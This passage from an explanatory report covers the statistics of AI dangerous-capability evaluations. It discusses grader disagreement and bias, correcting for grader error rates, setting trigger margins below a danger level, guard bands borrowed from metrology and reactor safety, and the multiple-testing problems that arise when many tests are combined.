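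Experts disagree more about research and other professional work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs, and estimated their agreement at 77%. Ordinary agreement is probably lower, because these researchers had discussed their disagreements and the study kept only the judgments they felt strongly about. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, and two experts who each independently picked the better piece 82% of the time would agree about 71% of the time.

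METR also gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. The conditions were somewhat artificial, since the maintainers were reviewing old problems without their usual automated checks.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports even weaker agreement. Two experts rated AI-written analyses of lung cancer data, and their overall quality ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of agent in the study. The intraclass correlation was −0.15, but the sample was small, and this statistic falls towards zero or below when all the answers are of similar quality. A developer setting a margin therefore needs the disagreement in points as well as the correlation.

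Graders can agree almost completely when the questions are narrow. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters gave pass-or-fail verdicts on specific criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time. An AI grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. It wrongly failed some answers because it insisted on exact wording where experts accepted an equivalent. But agreement on each criterion doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. If a rubric for a laboratory protocol leaves out a necessary step, every grader who follows it will give too high a score to a protocol that misses that step.

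Some danger tests don't measure disagreement between graders. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. One expert graded every plan using a 14-item rubric. If the expert was generally strict, that would lower both groups' scores and largely cancel in a comparison between them, but it would bias a comparison of Beam's score with a fixed danger level.

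### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that stay

Suppose a grader's score is the sum of three parts: the score the answer deserves, an offset that is the same for every answer, and a random error that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Averaging over many answers reduces the random error but leaves the offset unchanged.

The AI grader in FUSE made both systematic and random errors. It scored the 50 harmful answers an average of 18.4 points higher than the experts did. The published range implies that these differences varied with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Averaging over 50 answers reduces the random error to 2.3 points, and averaging over 1,000 would reduce it to 0.5, but the 18.4-point offset would remain.

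On the harm scale, this offset makes models look more dangerous than the experts thought. The same grader also scored the models' resistance to pressure 23.8 points too high, which makes them look safer. That offset also varied, from 17 points for conversations the grader called safe to 40 for those it called unsafe, so subtracting the average would still leave the scores for the worst conversations too high.

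If a developer always uses the same grader, that grader's offset is systematic error. If the developer instead picks graders at random from a pool, the offset varies from one pick to the next and becomes random error. Averaging over *K* graders then divides the standard deviation of this error by about √*K*. The wording of the instructions to the model or the grader likewise becomes a source of random error only when evaluators try several wordings.

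The three experts in FUSE gave harmful answers average scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is a rough estimate of how much graders differ. If pass rates varied by a similar amount between experts, using one randomly chosen expert in the 100-task running example would raise the standard error from 5.0 points to 7.1. Using three experts who each graded everything would lower it to 5.8. The real figures could be quite different, because three people are too few to estimate the spread well.

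### What happens when evaluators vary the grader

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured how much of a score's variance comes from the choice of AI grader. Five models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, and the same five models graded all the answers. With one answer per question and one grader, the variance of a model's average score is

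(task variance + run variance + slip variance)/*n* + grader variance.

The last term, the variance from the choice of grader, is not divided by *n*, so only the other terms shrink as questions are added. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the four variances were 0.39, 0, 0.83 and 0.43. The choice of grader would account for about a quarter of the total on a single question, but it accounts for 97% on 80 questions. The share was above 94% for all five models.

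A developer with a fixed trigger could get opposite results from different graders. The weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged 8.4 with Llama as the grader, 8.0 when it graded itself, 7.2 with Gemini, 6.1 with GPT and 6.0 with Claude, so a trigger set at 7 would have gone off with three of the five graders.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the graders so that each scores an equal share of the answers. The offsets then cancel around the panel's average, and the developer pays for no extra grading. By their formula, this would cut the standard error of Claude's score from 0.66 points to 0.12. Human experts could rotate in the same way.

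Rotating graders can't remove a bias they all share. In FUSE, five other AI models rescored some of the harmful answers. The main grader had scored answers from GPT models about 8 points above their average, and the rest 1 to 3 points above it. The experts' scores were 18 points below the main grader's, so averaging over the AI graders would probably have left an error of at least 10 points. This figure is rough because the two comparisons used different sets of answers.

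Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes a method called total evaluation error that covers graders, prompts and tasks together. Evaluators first run a small pilot that combines different tasks, instructions, graders and repeated runs. They then use a statistical model to estimate how much variance comes from each source and from combinations of sources, such as one grader being unusually harsh on certain answers. With these estimates, they can calculate the standard error for any design they are considering and spend their budget where it will reduce error most.

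Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology. In the safety application, three AI graders scored 141 answers from four models. The choice of grader and its interactions with the answers and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much.

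Developers shouldn't use "two to three times" as a general multiplier. About 94% of the answers in the safety test were clearly safe, so scores varied little between tasks and the graders' share of the variance was bound to be large. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, tasks made up most of the variance and prompts only 2.7%. The multiplier also changes with the length of the test. When Messing compared AI graders on pairs of chatbot answers, the usual 95% interval from a single grader and prompt worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, it contained the target value only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around a biased average.

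Scores on tests graded by a program still depend on how evaluators set up the model. Messing, who treats an agent's scaffold as part of its prompt, reanalysed results from 17 models that had attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six scaffolds. Some scaffolds suited particular models better than others, which added variation with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

Differences between graders matter less if experts set the danger level using the same graders who score the model. For example, they could have the panel score a set of answers known to be dangerous and take the danger level from those scores. If the panel consistently scored too high or too low, the error would affect both the model's score and the danger level, and would largely cancel. But the developer would have to keep the same panel and instructions, and replacing an AI grader with a newer version could make the model's score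 no longer comparable to the danger level.

### Correcting for known error rates

When answers either pass or fail, two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The pass rate it reports is, on average,

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging gives the correction:

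true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is a classical result from 1978 that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to AI graders.

If a model truly succeeds on 50 of 100 tasks, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 will wrongly fail about 7.5 of the 50 good answers and wrongly pass about 2.5 of the 50 bad ones. The observed success rate will therefore average 45%. Errors in pass-or-fail grading cancel completely only when wrong passes and wrong fails are equally common. With this grader, that happens at a true success rate of 25%, and the grader overstates rates below that and understates rates above it.

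With the trigger at 50%, this 5-point shift raises the chance of missing a model exactly at the danger level from 46% to about 82%.

The correction gives (0.45 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40/0.80 = 50%. Dividing by 0.80 also multiplies the standard error by 1.25, from 5.0 points to 6.2. If the observed rate is below 5%, the corrected rate is negative, because this grader would pass 5% of answers even if every one was bad. For example, an observed rate of 3% becomes −2.5%, which evaluators would report as zero.

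The developer also has to estimate the error rates by having experts check some of the grader's verdicts. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate *θ* as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*C*(1 − *C*)/*m*₀]/(*S* + *C* − 1)²,

where *p* is the observed rate, *S* the sensitivity, *C* the specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of good and bad answers that experts have checked. In the example, the standard errors in points are:

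| Good and bad answers checked | Test of 100 tasks | Endless test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of each | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| 50 of each | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 of each | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 6.2 | 0 |

The table also shows when an AI grader is worth using. If experts have time to check 100 answers, they could grade the whole 100-task test themselves, with a standard error of 5.0 points. If they spend that time checking the AI grader instead, the standard error is 7.2 points on the same test, but 3.7 if the AI can then grade thousands more tasks. Danger tests are usually short of tasks, so experts should grade them directly if they can. Even with unlimited tasks, none of the seven AI graders that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat direct human grading.

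METR's adjustment for inconsistent maintainers is a special case of this correction. METR divided the maintainers' approval rates by 0.68, which is equivalent to assuming a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. A raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The 0.68 comes from only 47 changes, and METR's intervals don't include its uncertainty. That uncertainty alone means the 50% could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

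The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same on the test as on the answers that experts checked. The proportion of good answers can differ between the two sets, which some other methods don't allow, including prediction-powered inference, a popular way to combine a few human labels with many automated ones. But error rates often vary with the kind of answer, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates them separately for answers on which the AI grader is more or less confident. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. Developers should also check the grader on answers from the model under test, since error rates measured on an older model may no longer apply.

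### Testing against a limit with an imperfect grader

A developer may only need to know whether a model is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses a small set of answers labelled by people and a much larger set graded by AI. The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The developer chooses the acceptable risk of wrongly certifying a model, usually 5%. In a danger test, a "failure" would mean that the model completed a dangerous task, and a wrong certification would mean that a model had reached the danger threshold without being detected.

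The evaluators first estimate the AI grader's error rates from the human-labelled answers. They then calculate the average rate the grader would report for a model exactly at the limit. Finally, they set the cut-off 1.645 standard errors below that rate, so a model at the limit has a 5% chance of scoring below the cut-off. The standard error includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates, so fewer human labels make the test stricter.

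The paper's simulations use a failure-rate limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 AI-graded answers. If the AI grader catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers, the model passes only if its reported failure rate is below 20.7%, which corresponds to a corrected rate of 19.6%. The cut-off would be 17.9% with the 100 human labels alone, and 24.1% if the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly. The 10,000 AI-graded answers therefore help only a little, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the grader's error rates.

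Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, and the rate of wrong certifications stayed near the chosen 5%. Prediction-powered inference was often better at certifying safe models, but the new method has the advantage of showing how good a grader must be to be worth using. Like the usual confidence interval, the new method's formula becomes unreliable when failures are very rare or people have labelled only a handful of answers.

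Both this test and the correction formula assume the human labels are correct. If experts disagree, the grader's measured error depends on who supplied the labels. In FUSE, the AI grader scored harmful answers 14 points too high by the most generous expert's standard and 24 points too high by the strictest expert's.

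## How far below the danger level must the trigger sit for a single test?

Once a developer knows a test's standard error, the margin depends only on how often they are willing to miss a model exactly at the danger level.

The model is assumed to be dangerous unless its score is low enough, as in Feng and colleagues' test for certifying a model. Most scientific experiments start from the opposite assumption, that there is no effect, so a small or noisy experiment tends to end with a reassuring answer. When the starting assumption is danger, a small or noisy test leads to a pause unless the score is very low, which gives the developer a reason to improve the test.

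Of all the dangerous models, one with a true score exactly at the danger level is the hardest to catch. If evaluators tested it many times, its scores would roughly follow a bell curve centred on the danger level, with a spread equal to the standard error. In a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. A trigger at that point misses this model 5% of the time and misses more capable models less often. The general rule is

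trigger score = danger level − *z* × standard error,

where *z* depends on the acceptable chance of a missed crossing. It is 1.645 for a 5% chance, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

In the running example of 100 tasks and a danger level of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the margin is 1.645 × 5 = 8.2 points and the trigger is 41.8%. Scores on 100 tasks are whole percentages, so the developer would act at 42% or above. By exact calculation, a model at the danger level has a 4.4% chance of passing 41 tasks or fewer and being missed, compared with 46% when the trigger is set at 50%.

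The rule uses the standard error that a model at the danger level would have, whatever the tested model scores, so a developer can calculate and publish the trigger before testing anything. If the danger level were 20%, the standard error on 100 tasks would be 4.0 points, the margin 6.6 points and the trigger 13.4%.

### Margins for different tests

The table gives the margin, in points, for a danger level of 50% and a 5% chance of a missed crossing. Each lower row changes one condition from the first.

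| Conditions | 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, independent tasks, perfect grading | 16.4 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Four runs of each task | 11.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Tasks in families of five | 28.5 | 14.2 | 7.1 |
| One grader, from a pool whose pass rates vary by 8.7 points | 21.8 | 16.4 | 14.8 |

The second row assumes that task difficulty is spread evenly. If run-to-run variance were only a quarter of the total, as it was for one of the coding agents described earlier, four runs would reduce the 100-task margin to 7.4 points instead of 5.8. The third row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family.

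In the last row, differences between graders double the standard error on 100 tasks. This is plausible because Messing's corrected standard errors were two to three times the usual ones. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the margin in the other rows but reduces it by only 1.6 points in this one, because the grader's offset affects every answer.

On small tests, developers should use exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell-curve approximation. For 25 tasks, the rule gives a trigger of 33.6%, or 8.4 passes. If the developer acts at nine passes or more, the chance of missing a model at the danger level is 5.4%, slightly over the target. Acting at eight or more lowers it to 2.2%.

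As with reactor instruments, the multiplier has to be larger when the developer estimates the standard error from only a few repetitions. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) gives the example of a laboratory that screens animals for a banned steroid. The laboratory estimated its error from ten samples, so it used 1.83 instead of 1.645. With three repetitions, the multiplier would be 2.92.

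### The price in false trips

Lowering the trigger from 50% to 42% stops many more models that are safe. The table gives the chance that a model sets off each trigger on the 100-task test.

| True score | Trigger at 50% | Trigger at 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| 35% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 40% | 3% | 38% |
| 45% | 18% | 76% |
| 50% | 54% | 96% |
| 55% | 87% | Over 99% |

Suppose the developer also wants to keep false trips to 5%. The test can do this only for models whose true scores are at least another 1.645 standard errors below the trigger, at about 34% or lower. The test will often stop safe models that score between 34% and 50%, a zone about 16 points wide. If the developer moves the trigger, the zone moves with it but stays about as wide, and only a smaller standard error makes it narrower.

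The number of tasks that narrows the zone to a width *w* is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*²,

where *z*₁ sets the risk of a missed crossing, *z*₂ sets the risk of a false trip, and *p* is the danger level. With both risks at 5% and a danger level of 50%, a 10-point zone takes about 271 tasks. The trigger is then 45%, and a model with a true score of 40% has about a 5% chance of a false trip. A 5-point zone takes about 1,080 tasks.

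These figures are for independent tasks with perfect grading. If the tasks came in families of five, as in the table of margins, a 10-point zone would take about 810 tasks. Disagreement between graders can make a 10-point zone impossible, however many tasks there are. The three biology and chemistry experts in FUSE differed by about 5 points, and with one grader drawn from such a pool, the zone can't be narrower than 16 points. If five graders each marked every task, a 10-point zone would be possible with about 590 tasks.

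A score just above the trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. In the steroid example, a suspicious sample goes to a second test. An AI developer could likewise run a longer test when a model reaches the trigger, before committing to a long pause. However, if the second test can overrule the first, a dangerous model has two chances to be missed. If two independent tests each have a 5% chance of missing a model at the danger level, at least one will miss it nearly 10% of the time, so the developer would have to set both triggers lower.

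### Guard bands

Measurement scientists call this kind of margin a guard band and use it to decide whether a product meets a specification when the measurement is uncertain. The simplest rule accepts any product that measures within the limit. OIML calls this "shared risk" because the producer and the customer both bear the consequences of mistakes. It notes that the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% for measurements close to the limit.

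The alternative is guarded acceptance, which accepts a product only if it measures within the limit by some margin. A common default margin is two standard uncertainties, which limits the chance of accepting a bad product to at most 2.3%. In the running example, the margin would be 10 points and the trigger 40%.

A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit when the authorities want clear evidence before they penalise someone. OIML's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding should ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more.

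An AI policy works like the speeding rule if it calls for action only when a test shows with 95% confidence that a model has passed the danger level. In the running example, the developer would act only on a test score of 59% or above. The test would miss a model exactly at the danger level about 96% of the time, and a model with a true score of 60% about 38% of the time. Such a rule makes sense for speeding tickets because it protects the accused, but here it would protect the model rather than the public.

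OIML's examples from manufacturing use smaller guard bands than the default. In one, about 4.2% of the ball bearings a factory makes wobble more than the specification allows. The factory needs a guard band of only 1.3 standard uncertainties to keep the bad bearings it sells down to 0.1% of output, because most bearings are well within the limit. With that guard band, it also rejects good bearings that make up about 7.5% of output.

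The factory can set a precise margin because it has measured a large sample of its bearings and knows how often they come close to the limit. AI developers have no comparable record. They test a few models a year, and each is usually more capable than the last, so eventually one will have a true score near the danger level. A margin that works for that model is safer than one that works for the average model.

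### Setting the risk from the costs

Both 5% and 2.3% are choices rather than mathematical results. According to OIML, the balance between the two kinds of mistake is a business or policy decision that needs an economic analysis. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a rule for making that decision. Let *L* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from a needless delay. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous, given the test results, are no more than 1 to *L*.

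The rule is easiest to apply when there are only two possibilities. Suppose the model in the running example is either dangerous, with a true score of 50%, or safe, with a true score of 40%. Each task it passes multiplies the odds of danger by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and each task it fails multiplies them by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. If the developer thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test, the rule gives the following triggers.

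| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to a needless pause | Trigger | Missed crossings at 50% | False trips at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45% | 14% | 18% |
| 4 times | 42% | 4% | 38% |
| 10 times | 40% | 2% | 54% |
| 100 times | 34% | 0.04% | 91% |

Using the conventional 5% risk therefore means treating a missed crossing as only about four times as bad as a needless pause. That seems far too low for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. But the trigger also depends on the odds before the test. If the developer had good reason to think the model was 25 times as likely to be safe as dangerous, the trigger would also be 42% if a missed crossing were treated as 100 times as bad as a needless pause. A developer under commercial pressure may be too optimistic about those odds, so it would be better for someone else to set them.

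Nobody can estimate these costs precisely, but the trigger isn't very sensitive to them. Doubling the cost ratio lowers the trigger by only 1.7 points, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 5.7.

With a ratio of 100, the 100-task test stops nine in ten models with a true score of 40%, so it is hardly worth running for them. On a 1,000-task test, the same ratio puts the trigger at about 44%. The developer would then miss fewer than one in 10,000 models at the danger level and stop fewer than 1% of those at 40%. When a missed crossing would be very harmful, a longer test is better than a very low trigger on a short one.

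Developers can save some of that effort with a sequential probability ratio test, which updates the odds after each task and stops once they are decisive either way. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at an ICML 2026 event) adapts the test to dangerous capabilities and finds that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The developer has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the score looks low would raise the risk of a missed crossing.

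### The reactor dispute over 1.645 and 1.96

Nuclear engineers have disagreed about how many standard deviations the margin should be. The NRC's 2014 draft guidance required a margin equal to the full instrument error, about 1.96 standard deviations, which leaves a 2.5% chance of exceeding the limit.

The nuclear industry preferred 1.645, which allows 5%. In *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141*, Hutchins (2014) wrote for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, that 5% was the established basis for setpoints. He pointed to a General Electric method that the NRC had already approved.

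In about 2015, NRC staff drafted a reply that the agency never issued but later released in its *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. They denied that any rule had ever fixed the probability at 5% or 2.5%. In their view, the 2.5% simply resulted from the industry's own standard, which required engineers to subtract the full error.

The staff also estimated what the smaller margin would do to a whole protection system. Their example has four instrument channels and acts when any two of them trip, so it acts too late only if at least three channels are in error past the limit. If each channel has an independent probability *p* of such an error, the chance of that is

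4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴.

This probability is about one in 2,100 when *p* is 5% and one in 16,000 when *p* is 2.5%. Halving the risk in each channel makes the system nearly eight times safer, which matches the staff's informal estimate of 7.85. The staff considered the difference too large for "casual acceptance".

For a single AI test, using 1.96 instead of 1.645 matters much less, raising the margin in the running example from 8.2 points to 9.8. The lack of backup channels matters more. A developer who relies on one test with a 5% risk misses one in 20 models at the danger level, about 100 times the failure rate of the reactor system with the industry's smaller margin. To match that system with one test, the developer would need a *z* of 3.3, which puts the trigger at 33.5%. Running the same test four times wouldn't provide four independent channels, because every run would share the same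 tasks.

Some commenters also argued that the setpoint needs less margin because safety analyses are already cautious. The staff accepted this only where engineers could quantify that caution. AI developers may similarly argue that they need less margin because experts set the danger level below the point of real danger. If the experts recorded how far below they set it, the developer can count that distance towards the margin. Otherwise nobody knows whether it covers the random error.

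### Danger levels near zero

For some capabilities, even a low success rate is dangerous. If a model can carry out a serious cyberattack once in every hundred attempts, an attacker can keep trying until it works. The margin rule fails at such levels. With a danger level of 1% and 100 trials, the margin is 1.6 points, which would put the trigger below zero, so even a model that fails all 100 trials can't be cleared.

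A model with success rate *p* fails all of *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that probability to be at most 5%, *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). The rule of three comes from ln(0.05) being almost exactly −3. Evaluators need 299 trials without a success to rule out a success rate of 1%, and 29 to rule out 10%.

Small tests therefore support only weak claims. A model that fails all 20 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied exact statistical tests of this kind to published evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability. They found that several widely cited ones were too small to establish that result reliably at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

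A rule that allows no successes also produces many false trips. A model with a success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the danger level, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials. Evaluators can reduce false trips by running more trials and allowing one or two successes. In each row of the table, the risk of missing a model with a 1% success rate is 5%.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | False trips for a model at 0.1% |
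|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

The developer has to choose the row before the test. If evaluators see a success in the first 299 trials and only then decide to run 174 more and allow one success in total, a dangerous model gets an extra chance to pass.

Seven of the eight safety test sets examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* have at least 299 prompts, so a perfect result on any of those seven could rule out a harm rate of 1%. The paper also calculates how many prompts a perfect result must cover to justify release, assuming that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a delay, that the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe model has half the harm rate of a dangerous one. The number is 915 if a dangerous model's harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and more than 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

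These numbers assume independent prompts. If a test has 25 variations on each template, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, each prompt gives less than a third as much information as an independent one, so the test needs roughly 1,000 prompts instead of 299.

Evaluators also have to be clear about what counts as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful answers on four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce harm. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which matters more to an attacker who can ask repeatedly.

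When the danger level is very low, better attackers can be more useful than more prompts. The red-teaming paper illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a team of experts succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against dangerous models and 10% of its campaigns against acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If each prompt in a fixed set had a 0.1% chance of success against a dangerous model and a 0.05% chance against an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to cut the odds by as much.

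It is hard to find out whether the team succeeds 90% of the time. Evaluators would have to test the team on models known to have the capability, and the paper finds that developers almost never report such a success rate. A campaign also counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the experts choose each prompt based on the answers to the previous ones.

### When "no significant difference" leaves a large effect possible

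Some evaluations measure how much a model helps people by comparing a group that has the model with one that does not. The danger level is then a difference or ratio between the groups. The random error is often much larger than in a test of the model alone, because recruiting people is expensive, which keeps the groups small, and because few participants may succeed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked on their own on laboratory tasks that together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed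 the three core tasks.

Four people (5.2%) in the AI group succeeded and five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). This does not show that AI didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

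Suppose a policy set the danger level at a doubling of novices' success rate. If the developer started by assuming that the model was dangerous, this trial would not be enough to reject that assumption, because the interval includes 2. It would be enough if the danger level were a tripling. Whether the result clears the model therefore depends on the danger level, which the developer should have set before the trial.

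Hong and colleagues had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the rise they expected in the success rate, from 18.8% to 40.4%. The tasks were much harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues therefore describe the trial as underpowered.

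By a rough calculation, limiting missed crossings and false trips to 5% each would take about 1,100 participants, seven times as many as the trial had. This assumes that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and that the danger level is twice that rate.

A measure on which more people succeed can provide more information from the same number of participants. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to grow cells in culture, one of the three core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although the difference just missed significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

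They then combined the results from all the tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, but even with the data combined, the interval includes a doubling. The participants used the AI models of mid-2025, so a developer testing a current model would need a new trial.

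## How does the margin change when many tests are run many times?

The margins so far apply to one test and one decision. Developers usually run several tests on each model and repeat them during training, which makes it more likely that at least one result will be wrong by chance.

Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false trip on a particular safe model. If one trip is enough to stop the model, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer instead acts only when all ten tests trip, the safe model will almost never be stopped. But if each test has a 5% chance of missing a model at the danger level, the developer now has about a 40% chance of failing to stop that model.

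Drug trials have the same two problems. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, considers a useless drug tested on ten independent measures of benefit, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success. The drug appears to work on at least one of them 22% of the time. If a drug has to succeed on two measures, and the trial has an 80% chance of showing each real benefit, the trial has only a 64% chance of showing both.

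### Voting between tests

Some rules fall between "any" and "all" and require some number *k* of *m* tests to trip. The table shows four independent tests of the same danger, each with a 5% chance of either mistake.

| Tests that must trip | Missed crossings | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Under 0.001% | 18.5% |
| Two | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| Three | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| All four | 18.5% | Under 0.001% |

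The two-of-four rule used in reactors makes both needless and missed shutdowns rare, and it favours shutting down. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) lists 16 kinds of trip signal in a typical Westinghouse reactor. Any one kind can shut the reactor down, but most need two of three or two of four measurements to agree. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by holding a separate vote among the tests for each danger and acting if any vote passes, because a model that can help someone build a virus is no safer for being bad at hacking.

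Voting wastes information, because a test that misses its trigger by one point counts the same as one that misses by 20. With four tests of 100 tasks each, a two-of-four vote that limits each kind of mistake to 5% leaves a zone about 10 points wide where the decision is unreliable. Pooling the 400 tasks into one score narrows the zone to 8 points. Voting is still useful when one test might be badly broken, because a single wildly wrong score can distort an average but counts for only one vote.

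### Why AI tests are less independent than reactor channels

All these figures assume that the tests err independently. Even reactor channels aren't fully independent. Eide and colleagues estimated that the Westinghouse protection system would fail about twice in 100,000 demands, and that about 95% of this risk came from common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components at once. Nearly half of the risk came from a pair of similar electronic cards, one in each half of the system.

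A small shared cause of error greatly raises a voting rule's miss rate. If a tenth of each AI test's missed crossings come from something that affects all four tests, such as a faulty scaffold, the two-of-four rule misses a model at the danger level 0.5% of the time instead of 0.05%. The shared cause accounts for 93% of those misses.

Software makes shared causes of failure more likely. According to a report prepared for the NRC, engineers could usually assume that older analog channels would fail together only through slow processes such as corrosion, but this no longer holds for systems containing software. AI tests share much more than software, often including the same prompts, scaffold, and AI grader, and tasks written by the same few experts.

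Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem for graders. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The effective number of independent graders is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of graders and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Even an endless panel with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were worth about 3.5 on a different task, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

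Whole danger tests may be less correlated than graders marking the same answers, because the tests use different tasks. But a developer who wants to treat them as independent should measure the correlation first. Adding a different kind of test also helps. In Eide and colleagues' analysis, letting operators shut the reactor down by hand cut the estimated failure rate by about 75%, mainly because the manual signal bypassed the vulnerable cards. A trial with human participants and expert graders could similarly bypass weaknesses that a set of automated tests share.

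### Which mistake does a correction prevent?

The simplest standard correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni method, divides the acceptable risk equally among them. A total risk of 5% over ten tests allows 0.5% for each. The correction can raise or lower a trigger score, depending on which mistake the 5% refers to.

Most scientists try to avoid announcing an effect that isn't there, which corresponds to a false trip. On the 100-task test with a trigger of 42%, a model with a true score of 34% has roughly a 5% chance of a false trip. Reducing that chance to 0.5% requires a trigger of 47%, which raises the chance of missing a model at the danger level of 50% from 4% to 24%. A developer who applied the textbook correction this way would lose most of the margin.

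Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the corrections in the other direction, to the 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model. Splitting that risk equally across ten tests leaves 0.5% for each, which widens the margin from 8.2 to 12.9 percentage points and lowers the trigger to about 37%. If the danger level is a 1% success rate, evaluators need 528 trials without a success instead of 299.

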